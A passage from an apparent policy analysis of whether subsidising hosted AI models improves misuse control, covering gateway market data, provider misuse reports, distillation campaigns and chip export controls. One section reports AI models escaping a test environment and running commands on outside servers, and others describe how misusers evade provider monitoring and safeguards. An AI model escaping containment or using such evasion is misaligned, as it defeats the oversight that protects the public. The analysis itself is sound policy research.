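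Few models stay popular for long on the gateways. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. But switching models doesn't necessarily mean switching providers. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models was hardly affected. A closed provider can keep customers through many model changes if each new version is good enough.

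Larger firms may switch between models less. Demirer and colleagues also had records of firms that bought AI through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In mid-2025, about half used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their tokens to a single model. They conclude that most firms using several models were experimenting. However, Azure then offered few closed models other than OpenAI's, and firms could have bought other models elsewhere.

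Users seem to be most loyal to the first model that solves their problem. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later. Although most had left by then, this was a much higher share than among people who started later. They suggest that the early users built their systems around the model. This loyalty depends on being the first to offer a new ability, so a subsidy would have to pay for better models to create it.

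Closed laboratories have also adapted by publishing weights. Taboga points to OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma, some of which run on consumer hardware. Companies can profit from this if free models bring them customers for other services. But it also means that the companies that would supply the controllable option are adding to the alternatives to it.

### What the gateways leave out

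Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled about 1% or less of the market for AI sold through APIs in 2025. Its customers are disproportionately young companies and independent developers who chose a service that makes it easy to switch between models. Large firms often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through a cloud company, and OpenRouter's data don't include those purchases or subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tunguz accepts that open models are still only a fraction of all AI use, whatever their share on OpenRouter.

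Gateway data is therefore a better guide to how fast price-conscious developers can switch than to the market as a whole. It doesn't show whether other buyers will follow or whether these developers will always be the easiest customers to lose.

Nearly all this open-weight traffic is hosted, which is the most important point for the control strategy. A developer on OpenRouter who switches from Claude to DeepSeek usually moves to a third-party host rather than self-hosting. A fall in the closed share from 62% to 23% therefore doesn't mean that the monitored share fell by the same amount.

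How much control remains over the use of an open model depends on the host. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for OpenRouter's customers in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Most of the growth came from hosts of open models, so a customer refused by one host has more alternatives. By contrast, a large firm may use a Chinese model through a supplier it already trusts. Databricks, an American data company, hosts open-weight models including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen for businesses and tracks how its customers use them. A bank or hospital that wants a contract and someone to hold responsible can therefore get both without a closed model, which weakens one of buyers' main reasons for paying more for closed models.

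There seems to be no reliable estimate of the amount of self-hosting. Nagle and Yue think a full count of open-model use is nearly impossible, because people can run the models where no one else can measure their use. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all current measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise" and uses hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks as the main indicators. Download counts are also unreliable, because one download can serve thousands of people, while an automated system may download the same model every day and never use it.

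### Who could run Kimi K3

The size of the best open models limits self-hosting for now. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes and a typical server has eight of them, so K3 would need at least three servers, or 24 processors. At an assumed $30,000 each, the processors alone would cost about $720,000.

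Renting the same machines for an assumed $2.50 per processor per hour would cost about $44,000 a month. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens sent to K3 and $15 per million tokens K3 generates. For a customer who sends nine tokens for every one received, the average is $4.20 per million. Even if the machines could handle the work and the engineers cost nothing, a firm would need to use more than 10 billion tokens a month before renting became cheaper than paying Moonshot, so few firms would self-host K3 to save money.

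Someone who wanted privacy for a single job would pay much less. Renting 24 processors for a day at the same rate would cost about $1,440. The user would also need the skill to set them up and a cloud company willing to rent them. The hardware cost is therefore a stronger barrier to everyday business use than to brief, deliberate misuse by a capable person.

Taboga notes that Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscriptions days after the release because it did not have enough hardware to meet demand. As long as the best open models are this large, most people will have to use them through a limited number of companies, and a government could in principle ask those companies to monitor that use.

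That advantage may not last for any given level of ability. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Much of a fall like that comes from smaller and more efficient models, which also need less hardware. A user content with last year's abilities may be able to get them on a much cheaper machine.

### What it would cost to match open prices

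Nagle and Yue give a rough estimate that switching from closed models to open ones would have saved customers $24.8 billion a year. For each closed model in each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open one that was both cheaper and better on a given test. Switching to these replacements would have saved OpenRouter's customers about 70% of all spending, and Nagle and Yue applied that percentage to an estimated market of $35.1 billion for 2025. Other estimates of the market's size and other ways of choosing the replacement gave savings between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

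If closed providers had matched the prices of those open models and kept every customer, they would have given up the same $24.8 billion, which was most of their revenue from selling API access. Covering the difference would have cost a government the same amount, and would probably cost more now because use has grown so much.

Extra customers would be unlikely to make up the loss. A provider that cut its price to a sixth would need to sell six times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and would have to pay for the computers to produce them as well as for training. A host running someone else's open model doesn't pay for training, so it can charge little more than the cost of its hardware. A closed laboratory that did the same would have little left to train its next model, and would risk losing the lead in quality that persuades customers to pay more.

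A general price cut would also mostly benefit buyers who had not left, because 86% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August still went to closed models at their existing prices. The larger payments in the Bing experiment were so expensive for the same reason.

A provider can instead compete with a separate, cheaper model. The price of a token can be misleading here, since some models use far more tokens than others to do the same work. Taboga reports what it cost in July 2026 to run one standard set of tests on each of these models:

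| Model | Type | Price per million tokens, input and output | Cost of the whole set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 and $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 and $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 and $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3.00 and $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $1.40 and $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 and $6.00 | $640 |

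Grok 4.5 cost more per token than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, but less to run on the whole set of tests. Both were somewhat less capable than K3. At this level of capability, the closed model, Grok 4.5, was already cheaper without any subsidy, although GLM-5.2 was more than three times as fast.

At the top of the market, the gap was much smaller than the sixfold difference of 2025. To match K3's cost on these tests, OpenAI would have had to cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 29%, and Anthropic would have had to cut the price of Opus 4.8 by 35%. K3 was also slower than both, so smaller cuts might have been enough for many buyers.

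Moonshot has less control over K3's price than OpenAI has over Sol's, because once other companies can run K3's weights, competition can push the price down towards the cost of the hardware, as it did for DeepSeek's models. A closed provider that matched K3's current price might have to cut its own again within months. A subsidy would cost least for work where a closed model is already close on price, such as the coding tasks that won customers for Grok Code Fast 1. It would cost most where many hosts sell a good open model at cost, which is also where use has been growing fastest.

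## What hosting lets anyone see and stop

Winning customers back to hosted models reduces risk only if providers notice misuse and stop it. The best public evidence of how well providers do this is the misuse reports that the largest AI companies have published since 2024.

### What the misuse reports contain

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and described more than 40 networks that broke its rules (OpenAI, 2025). Some belonged to authoritarian governments, and others to scammers, hackers and propagandists. Anthropic has analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it knew enough about to study in detail.

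Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account, covering December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases include a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, a network of about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, and a group in Yemen writing guidance software for missiles. Anthropic banned the accounts and, where appropriate, shared information with other companies and governments.

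Hosting limited the harm in some of these cases. Social media companies usually see propaganda only once it is circulating, but an AI provider can see people planning and writing it. Anthropic shut down a commercial surveillance platform while it was still a pilot. A researcher working on dangerous changes to bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

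In other cases the misuse continued for some time before Anthropic ended it:

| Case | How long the known misuse lasted | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker attacking European political groups and media | A month, on stolen API keys | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang | About three weeks, on one stolen key | Attacked several other organisations |
| Researcher working on bird flu | Several weeks | Thousands of messages |
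| Studio running fake dating apps | At least two weeks | About 2.4 million messages, with at least 25,000 people |
| Reseller with more than a dozen hidden customers | Days | Tens of thousands of messages |

Hackers can do their damage long before a provider bans them. In one attack, the ShinyHunters group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban weeks later may prevent the next attack, but only a refusal at the time could have prevented that one. Stricter automatic refusals would catch more of hackers' requests, but would also block more honest customers.

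Providers also depend on outsiders to find misuse. Tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations it describes. One came from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries and the other from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian case that began with a lead from WhatsApp. An outsider could also discover that criminals were using a self-hosted model, but there would be no account for a provider to close.

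### What the reports can't show

The reports count only the misuse that providers found, so they don't show what share of misuse was caught. Anthropic's 832 bans would cover most of the people using Claude for hacking if there were 1,000 of them, but fewer than 1% if there were 100,000. A rise in bans could mean better detection or more crime. Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they aren't typical. A provider could estimate its detection rate by having testers attempt realistic misuse and counting how many attempts it caught.

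Several accounts can also belong to the same person, as when one man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write fake news. People can come back after a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it, and the operator was back within days. OpenAI (2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had disrupted to people whose earlier operation OpenAI had shut down the year before. They had moved from one closed provider to another, so a second company could still catch them.

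A refusal doesn't always stop the project either. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the wider programme ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own computers. OpenAI learned a great deal about Chinese methods but did not prevent the operation. Social media companies limited the campaign's reach by removing many of its accounts, and hardly anyone looked at the rest.

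### Which models criminals use

Nobody knows how much misuse happens on hosted models and how much on self-hosted ones, because each provider sees only its own customers and no provider sees self-hosting. But people can avoid a provider's safeguards. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face.

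Even so, many criminals use hosted models, and some of the evidence does not depend on a provider having caught them. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. Researchers learned this from a copy of the hacker's files. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers malicious programs that query an AI model while they run. One used Google's Gemini. Another, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, sent its requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosting service. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a tool that was sold to criminals as a custom-built AI but ran on commercial products, including Gemini.

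Criminals also trade in stolen access to Claude. They look for API keys that companies have accidentally exposed, then use them or sell them to unauthorised resellers. They would probably not bother if free open-weight models served their customers as well. But a stolen key also provides computing power at the victim's expense, and the provider's records at first point to the victim as the source of the misuse. A subsidy would do little to attract people who already pay nothing.

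Even people with good open-weight models available sometimes prefer a foreign hosted one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write propaganda. They had to disguise their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, whereas Chinese models were freely available. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose ChatGPT. Convenience is an unlikely reason, so it was probably habit or better results.

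More capable users often keep a substitute ready. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. By the time Anthropic banned the group in Yemen, the group had built a simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude. Because of this multi-homing, a provider may see much of a dangerous project and still be unable to end it.

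### Third-party hosts and zero retention

Third-party hosts of open-weight models could watch for misuse, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their own models, but these hosts have published little about what they check. Companies may also keep customers' conversations for purposes other than safety. In 2025, for instance, OpenRouter gave customers a 1% discount for letting it store their requests and the answers.

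Anthropic makes more serious allegations about Moonshot and DeepSeek, Chinese developers that host their own models. It alleges that they secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and kept some of these exchanges as training data. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One user, who Anthropic thinks probably worked for the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi was analysing surveillance data about a particular person. The user had chosen a Chinese model and almost certainly didn't know that Anthropic could see the data.

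How far back closed providers can check what customers have done depends on how long they keep the text. In 2025, OpenAI's standard API terms allowed it to keep requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some business customers instead had zero-retention agreements, under which the provider deletes the text once it has answered.

Under such an agreement, a filter can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't later reread a conversation or connect it with earlier ones. Misuse is often visible only in a series of requests. Anthropic describes a purchasing manager in Moscow who used Claude to buy restricted European goods through intermediaries. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists each looked like ordinary office work, but together they showed an attempt to evade trade controls.

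Zero retention also helped hide the virologists' platform. One of its users was seeking funds to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A filter blocked the request, which led Anthropic to investigate, but the platform had been sending researchers' requests through a service that kept no record of them. After the ban, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through Anthropic's partners, with zero retention. The operator also began using other companies' models for the biology requests that Claude would refuse.

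Anthropic concludes that it can offer its models' most advanced biological abilities safely only if it keeps some data and checks who its customers are. But hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want zero data retention, and stored conversations can be exposed in ways the provider didn't intend. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, although the order didn't cover customers with zero-retention agreements.

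Zero retention lowers *k*, the cost of control to the user, so it would bring more privacy-conscious firms to hosted models. But it does so by giving up some of the monitoring that was the reason to attract them. A provider could limit this loss by offering zero retention only to customers whose identity and business it has checked, and by forbidding them to resell access.

### Who moves when hosted models get cheaper

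A subsidy for hosted models may mostly attract users who don't need monitoring. In an invented example, it raises the share of ordinary users who use hosted models from 60% to 90%, but the share of misusers who use them rises only from 50% to 55%, because misusers have more to lose from monitoring. If providers stop 40% of misuse attempts on hosted models and nobody stops any elsewhere, the share of all attempts stopped rises from 20% to 22%.

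If a million people used AI and 1,000 of them each attempted one misuse, the subsidy would move about 300,000 ordinary users to hosted models and stop 20 more attempts. Providers could stop the same number without moving anyone by raising the share of hosted misuse they stop from 40% to 44%. If half of the people they stopped tried again and succeeded with a self-hosted model, the subsidy would prevent only 10 more misuses.

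The result depends on how many misusers move:

| Misusers on hosted models after the subsidy | Attempts stopped per 100 | Share of hosted misuse that providers would have to stop to match this without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 22 | 44% |
| 65% | 26 | 52% |
| 80% | 32 | 64% |

In the last row, the share of misusers on hosted models rises by 30 percentage points, as it does among ordinary users. Some misusers may well behave like ordinary users, because they are careless or unskilled and take whatever is easiest. When OpenAI investigated scam centres in Cambodia, it found users who had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". The man in Bangladesh called his program "fake_news_3.py". Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their employers. People like these might never set up their own model if a hosted one was cheap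 and already on their phone.

However, careless people are the easiest to catch, so they are probably overrepresented in the providers' reports. The value of the subsidy depends on whether Commey's opportunists or the sophisticated adversaries do more harm. Scams and harassment rely on large numbers of ordinary operators, and monitoring can catch many of them. A single capable group could do far more damage with a pathogen, and is more likely to plan how to evade the provider.

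### Copying a model through its API

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. If a rival does it without permission, some of a closed model's abilities can end up in an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Shevlane's structured access was meant to prevent users from reproducing a model, but users can still keep the model's answers.

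Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. In September Anthropic published much larger figures for 2026:

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
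|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in showing that they depend on its models. But other companies report the same problem. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy models.

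On the busiest day, Alibaba's operators made nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. Individual requests may not look suspicious, but a provider that can compare thousands of accounts may notice that they all request the same kind of thing. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that an API's owner is therefore better placed than any regulator to detect copying. Even so, detection often comes late. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, but MiniMax still collected about 13 million exchanges in all. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

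Bans have not kept the copiers out. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so it could replace any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly switched to another group. Stronger safeguards on one model can also push copiers to other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's staff gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

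A subsidy for hosted models would also make them cheaper to copy. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, 151 million answers at Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million tokens would cost about $7.5 million. Halving the price would save the copier almost $4 million. Many copiers pay with stolen cards or keys, so price is not their main obstacle. Even so, a provider that wanted to offer very low prices would have to restrict large, repetitive use.

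It is less clear how much a copier gains. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned its style well enough to impress human judges but improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. In January 2025, however, DeepSeek reported large gains, at least in mathematics and programming, from training small models on about 800,000 examples, most of which included reasoning written out by its own R1 model. This helps explain why several of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning as well as its final answers.

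Anthropic says its research shows that a model trained on another model's answers (distillation) can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if those answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Taboga treats how well distillation works and what it costs as unresolved. The copier still needs a capable model to train and the computers to train it on, and must collect new answers whenever the original improves. Hosting can therefore preserve the closed model's lead, but probably for less time than if nobody could copy its answers.

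### When the provider loses control

A provider can control who uses a model without fully controlling the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Stout recounts that the models combined several previously unknown software flaws, escaped the test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI held the weights and ran the hardware, and no outside customer was involved. It had all the formal powers that the control strategy relies on, but they didn't prevent the break-in.

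This weakens the assumption that moving use to a few large companies makes AI safer by itself. It isn't an argument for open weights, since someone who self-hosted an equally capable model could have the same accident with even less supervision. Stout argues that if governments restrict open-weight models while tolerating poor security at closed providers, they protect those providers from competition and leave the public to bear the risk. A subsidy without security conditions would have a similar effect. Stout wants laboratories to show that they can contain their own models before they ask governments to restrict open ones, and a government could demand the same before subsidising a laboratory.

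## Withdrawn access to chips and models, and the moves to substitutes

Customers may leave the controllable option because a supplier, or the supplier's government, has cut someone off or could do so. In AI, the longest record of this is for chips. Once a chip has been exported, the exporting country's government usually can't see how the buyer uses it or take it back. But it can stop the manufacturer from selling that buyer more chips, which matters to anyone who needs newer ones every few years.

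### The argument for Chinese dependence on Nvidia

Most AI developers use Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics processors for general computing. CUDA works only on Nvidia's chips. Developers have spent years writing and tuning AI programs with it, so a laboratory that switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite and retest much of its code. CUDA also has network effects, because programmers learn the system that most employers use.

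Some American officials wanted to keep Chinese developers on CUDA. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", while withholding the best ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has an obvious commercial interest in the same policy. In written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

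Other officials wanted to deny China advanced computing altogether. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the controls of 2022 to 2024 expanded from chips to the machines and software for making them, and then to the components of those machines. Denying access is hard to combine with making buyers dependent, because they will depend on a supply only if they can count on it.

### Bans, permissions and refusals

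The US government has tightened and loosened its chip export rules several times since 2022. Most of this history comes from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

| When | What the US government did | What Nvidia or China did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100 | Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links between chips |
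| October 2023 | Extended the controls to those versions | Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia said it would adapt the H20 |
| August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | China raised security concerns about the H20 |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200, for 25% of the proceeds | China held back most imports |
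| August 2026 | | China admitted a limited number of H200s |
| November 2026 | Restricted exports to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China |

China discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Washington allowed them. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted senior Chinese officials and contributed to their decision. This suggests that a government trying to make foreign customers dependent can undermine that aim by announcing it.

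China's treatment of the H200 is more revealing, because this time the sellers, the buyers and the American government were all willing to trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. But most of each company's American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By November, though Chinese technology companies still wanted the chips, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

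Nvidia then gave up on the arrangement, at least for now. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in its latest quarter but left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast.

### What Chinese buyers use now

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips, by Huang's estimate in the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it had 34% of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28%, according to the research firm IDC's figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huang's and IDC's figures may not cover the same products, but a difference in definition is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

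China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these chips to China in that half-year, 44% fewer than a year earlier. The stockpile in Hong Kong was almost as large as those shipments. If IDC's market shares are based on the number of chips sold, the whole market was about 2 million chips and Huawei sold about 560,000.

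The rest of the market includes Chinese suppliers such as Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head. Together with Huawei, they had passed 50% of the market by July, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to Li (2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Nvidia's CUDA software is probably part of the reason. Running a finished model uses a fairly small set of operations, which engineers can adapt to a new chip. Training one can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, so faults in unfamiliar hardware or software are much more expensive. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after repeated technical problems, using Huawei's only to run the model.

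According to Stout, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. If so, even the best Chinese models may still depend on American hardware. Lock-in has lasted longest for the most demanding work, because the substitutes are weakest there.

### Plans that came before the controls

China had intended to replace foreign chips long before it lost access to them. In 2014 its government published a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted Nvidia's. The Congressional Research Service notes that China tends to limit foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies improve. Some of Nvidia's losses would probably have come eventually regardless of US policy.

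But if Huang's estimate is roughly right, eight years of that plan had hardly affected Nvidia's share. Chinese companies could buy a better chip with better software, and had little reason to help Huawei improve by buying an inferior one. The controls changed this by removing the best American chips from the market, which guaranteed Chinese manufacturers some customers, and by making dependence on the remaining ones look risky. The AEC had done something similar for Urenco when it turned away orders for enriched uranium.

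Much of the fall in Nvidia's share doesn't count as defection in the sense used here, because the customers weren't allowed to buy. The refusal of licensed chips in 2025 and 2026 does count, but the Chinese government made that decision despite the chips' price and convenience. Most companies would apparently have kept buying them for those reasons.

The refusal might also be partly a negotiating tactic. The Congressional Research Service suggests that China may have used its security complaints about the H20 to press for better chips and more disclosure of technology. If so, a generous enough offer might still bring China back. What happened with the H200, a much better chip than the H20, makes that less likely.

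The chip controls may also have increased the supply of open-weight models, the main alternative to closed ones. Stout quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, attributing China's open-weight strategy partly to the controls. A plausible reason is that a company without enough chips to serve the world can still win users abroad by letting others host its model. This can't be the only motive for publishing weights, since Meta did so without a chip shortage.

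### What an earlier export control did to research

The best evidence on whether export controls cause innovation comes from an earlier US measure, the "China Rule". From June 2007, it required licences for certain products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Exporters often couldn't tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so many stopped selling. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how Chinese firms responded.

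The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, and officials removed 18 of them after a review. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported at least one of the 59 remaining categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only the removed goods. They used customs, company and patent records up to 2013 to measure how much each group changed after 2007, and attributed the difference between those changes to the rule. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms, events in each county in each year, and firms' earlier growth and research.

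| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled goods | Change compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Number of inventors named on patents | +30.4% |

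Firms replaced only part of the lost supply by buying from other countries, and they did more research. Their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. The number of their patent applications that were later granted rose as well, which suggests that they weren't just filing weak applications or copying foreign designs. Private firms account for most of the increase, though the sample included too few state-owned firms to say much about them.

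The response of Chinese suppliers is more relevant to Huawei. Suppliers in the controlled industries filed 361% more patents related to controlled goods than the comparison suppliers. The percentage is so large because the base was only about 0.02 patents per supplier, and the increase was 0.07. This estimate is also weaker than the others, because the records of who supplied whom begin only in 2014. A company that developed a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it would appear in those records as if it had been a supplier all along.

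Two other problems limit the study. Officials dropped goods from the list partly because China could buy them elsewhere, so the goods that stayed on it were harder to replace. China had also begun a fifteen-year programme in 2006 to promote home-grown technology. If its subsidies favoured products on the American list, some of the extra research would have happened anyway. When Liu and colleagues instead matched similar firms one to one, the increase in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically clear.

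Even so, research increased soon after the rule took effect and stayed higher for at least six years. The study doesn't establish whether the new products were as good as the American ones, or whether China's military was better or worse off. The controls on AI chips are stricter than the 2007 rule because they cover the machines needed to make a substitute. These controls may have slowed Huawei's progress while giving it more reason to keep trying.

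### Selling the whole stack

The American AI Exports Program is meant to keep other countries using American technology by making it easier to buy. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. The package can't include Chinese companies or technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

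The American government mostly offers help instead of money. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) lists diplomatic support, access to federal financing and faster review of export licences. In the terms used earlier, cheap financing acts like a subsidy, *s*, and faster licence review reduces the part of the cost of control, *k*, that the government created by requiring the licence.

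*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that American companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, three times as many as officials had expected, and that officials worried they had too few staff to run the programme. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". American trade officials abroad will offer the packages from a "menu", as Stan (2026) calls it in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

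These numbers measure sellers' interest in federal help, not foreign demand for the packages. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (Prokerala, 2026) points out that selection isn't an export contract. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Federal help would be wasted on those deals, just as money is wasted on paying people to use a search engine they had already chosen.

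A complete package is harder to leave than a single product, since changing the model might also mean changing the security tools and applications around it. A cautious government may not want one for the same reason, because it could lose several parts of its AI system in a single dispute with Washington. From 30 November, companies could also apply with only the parts that a particular foreign deal requires, so officials evidently expect some customers to want less than the full package.

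On 16 November 2026, the day the Commerce Department announced the 33 groups, its export control office reminded buyers of the risk. The office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, filed a rule requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cites a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. The office can add other countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

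The rule generally exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian company that wants its own data centre now needs a licence for the chips, whereas Microsoft could build one there without a licence. This makes self-hosting and local hosting more expensive relative to renting from an American company, which is close to what the control strategy recommends. Malaysia also learns from the rule that an American agency can decide who builds data centres on its territory.

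In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI service on Huawei's chips, but the government soon withdrew the announcement. A threat to switch to Huawei would not be very credible until the company makes enough chips for customers outside China.

In the Gulf, American control over chips has so far drawn customers closer to the United States. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed in 2023 to phase out Chinese equipment so it could keep working with American suppliers, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year. In November 2026 Qatar agreed to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Unlike China, both countries rely on the United States for their security, and neither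 has a chip industry to protect. They also made concessions to get the best available product, whereas the United States had offered China its second best.

### Bans on using models

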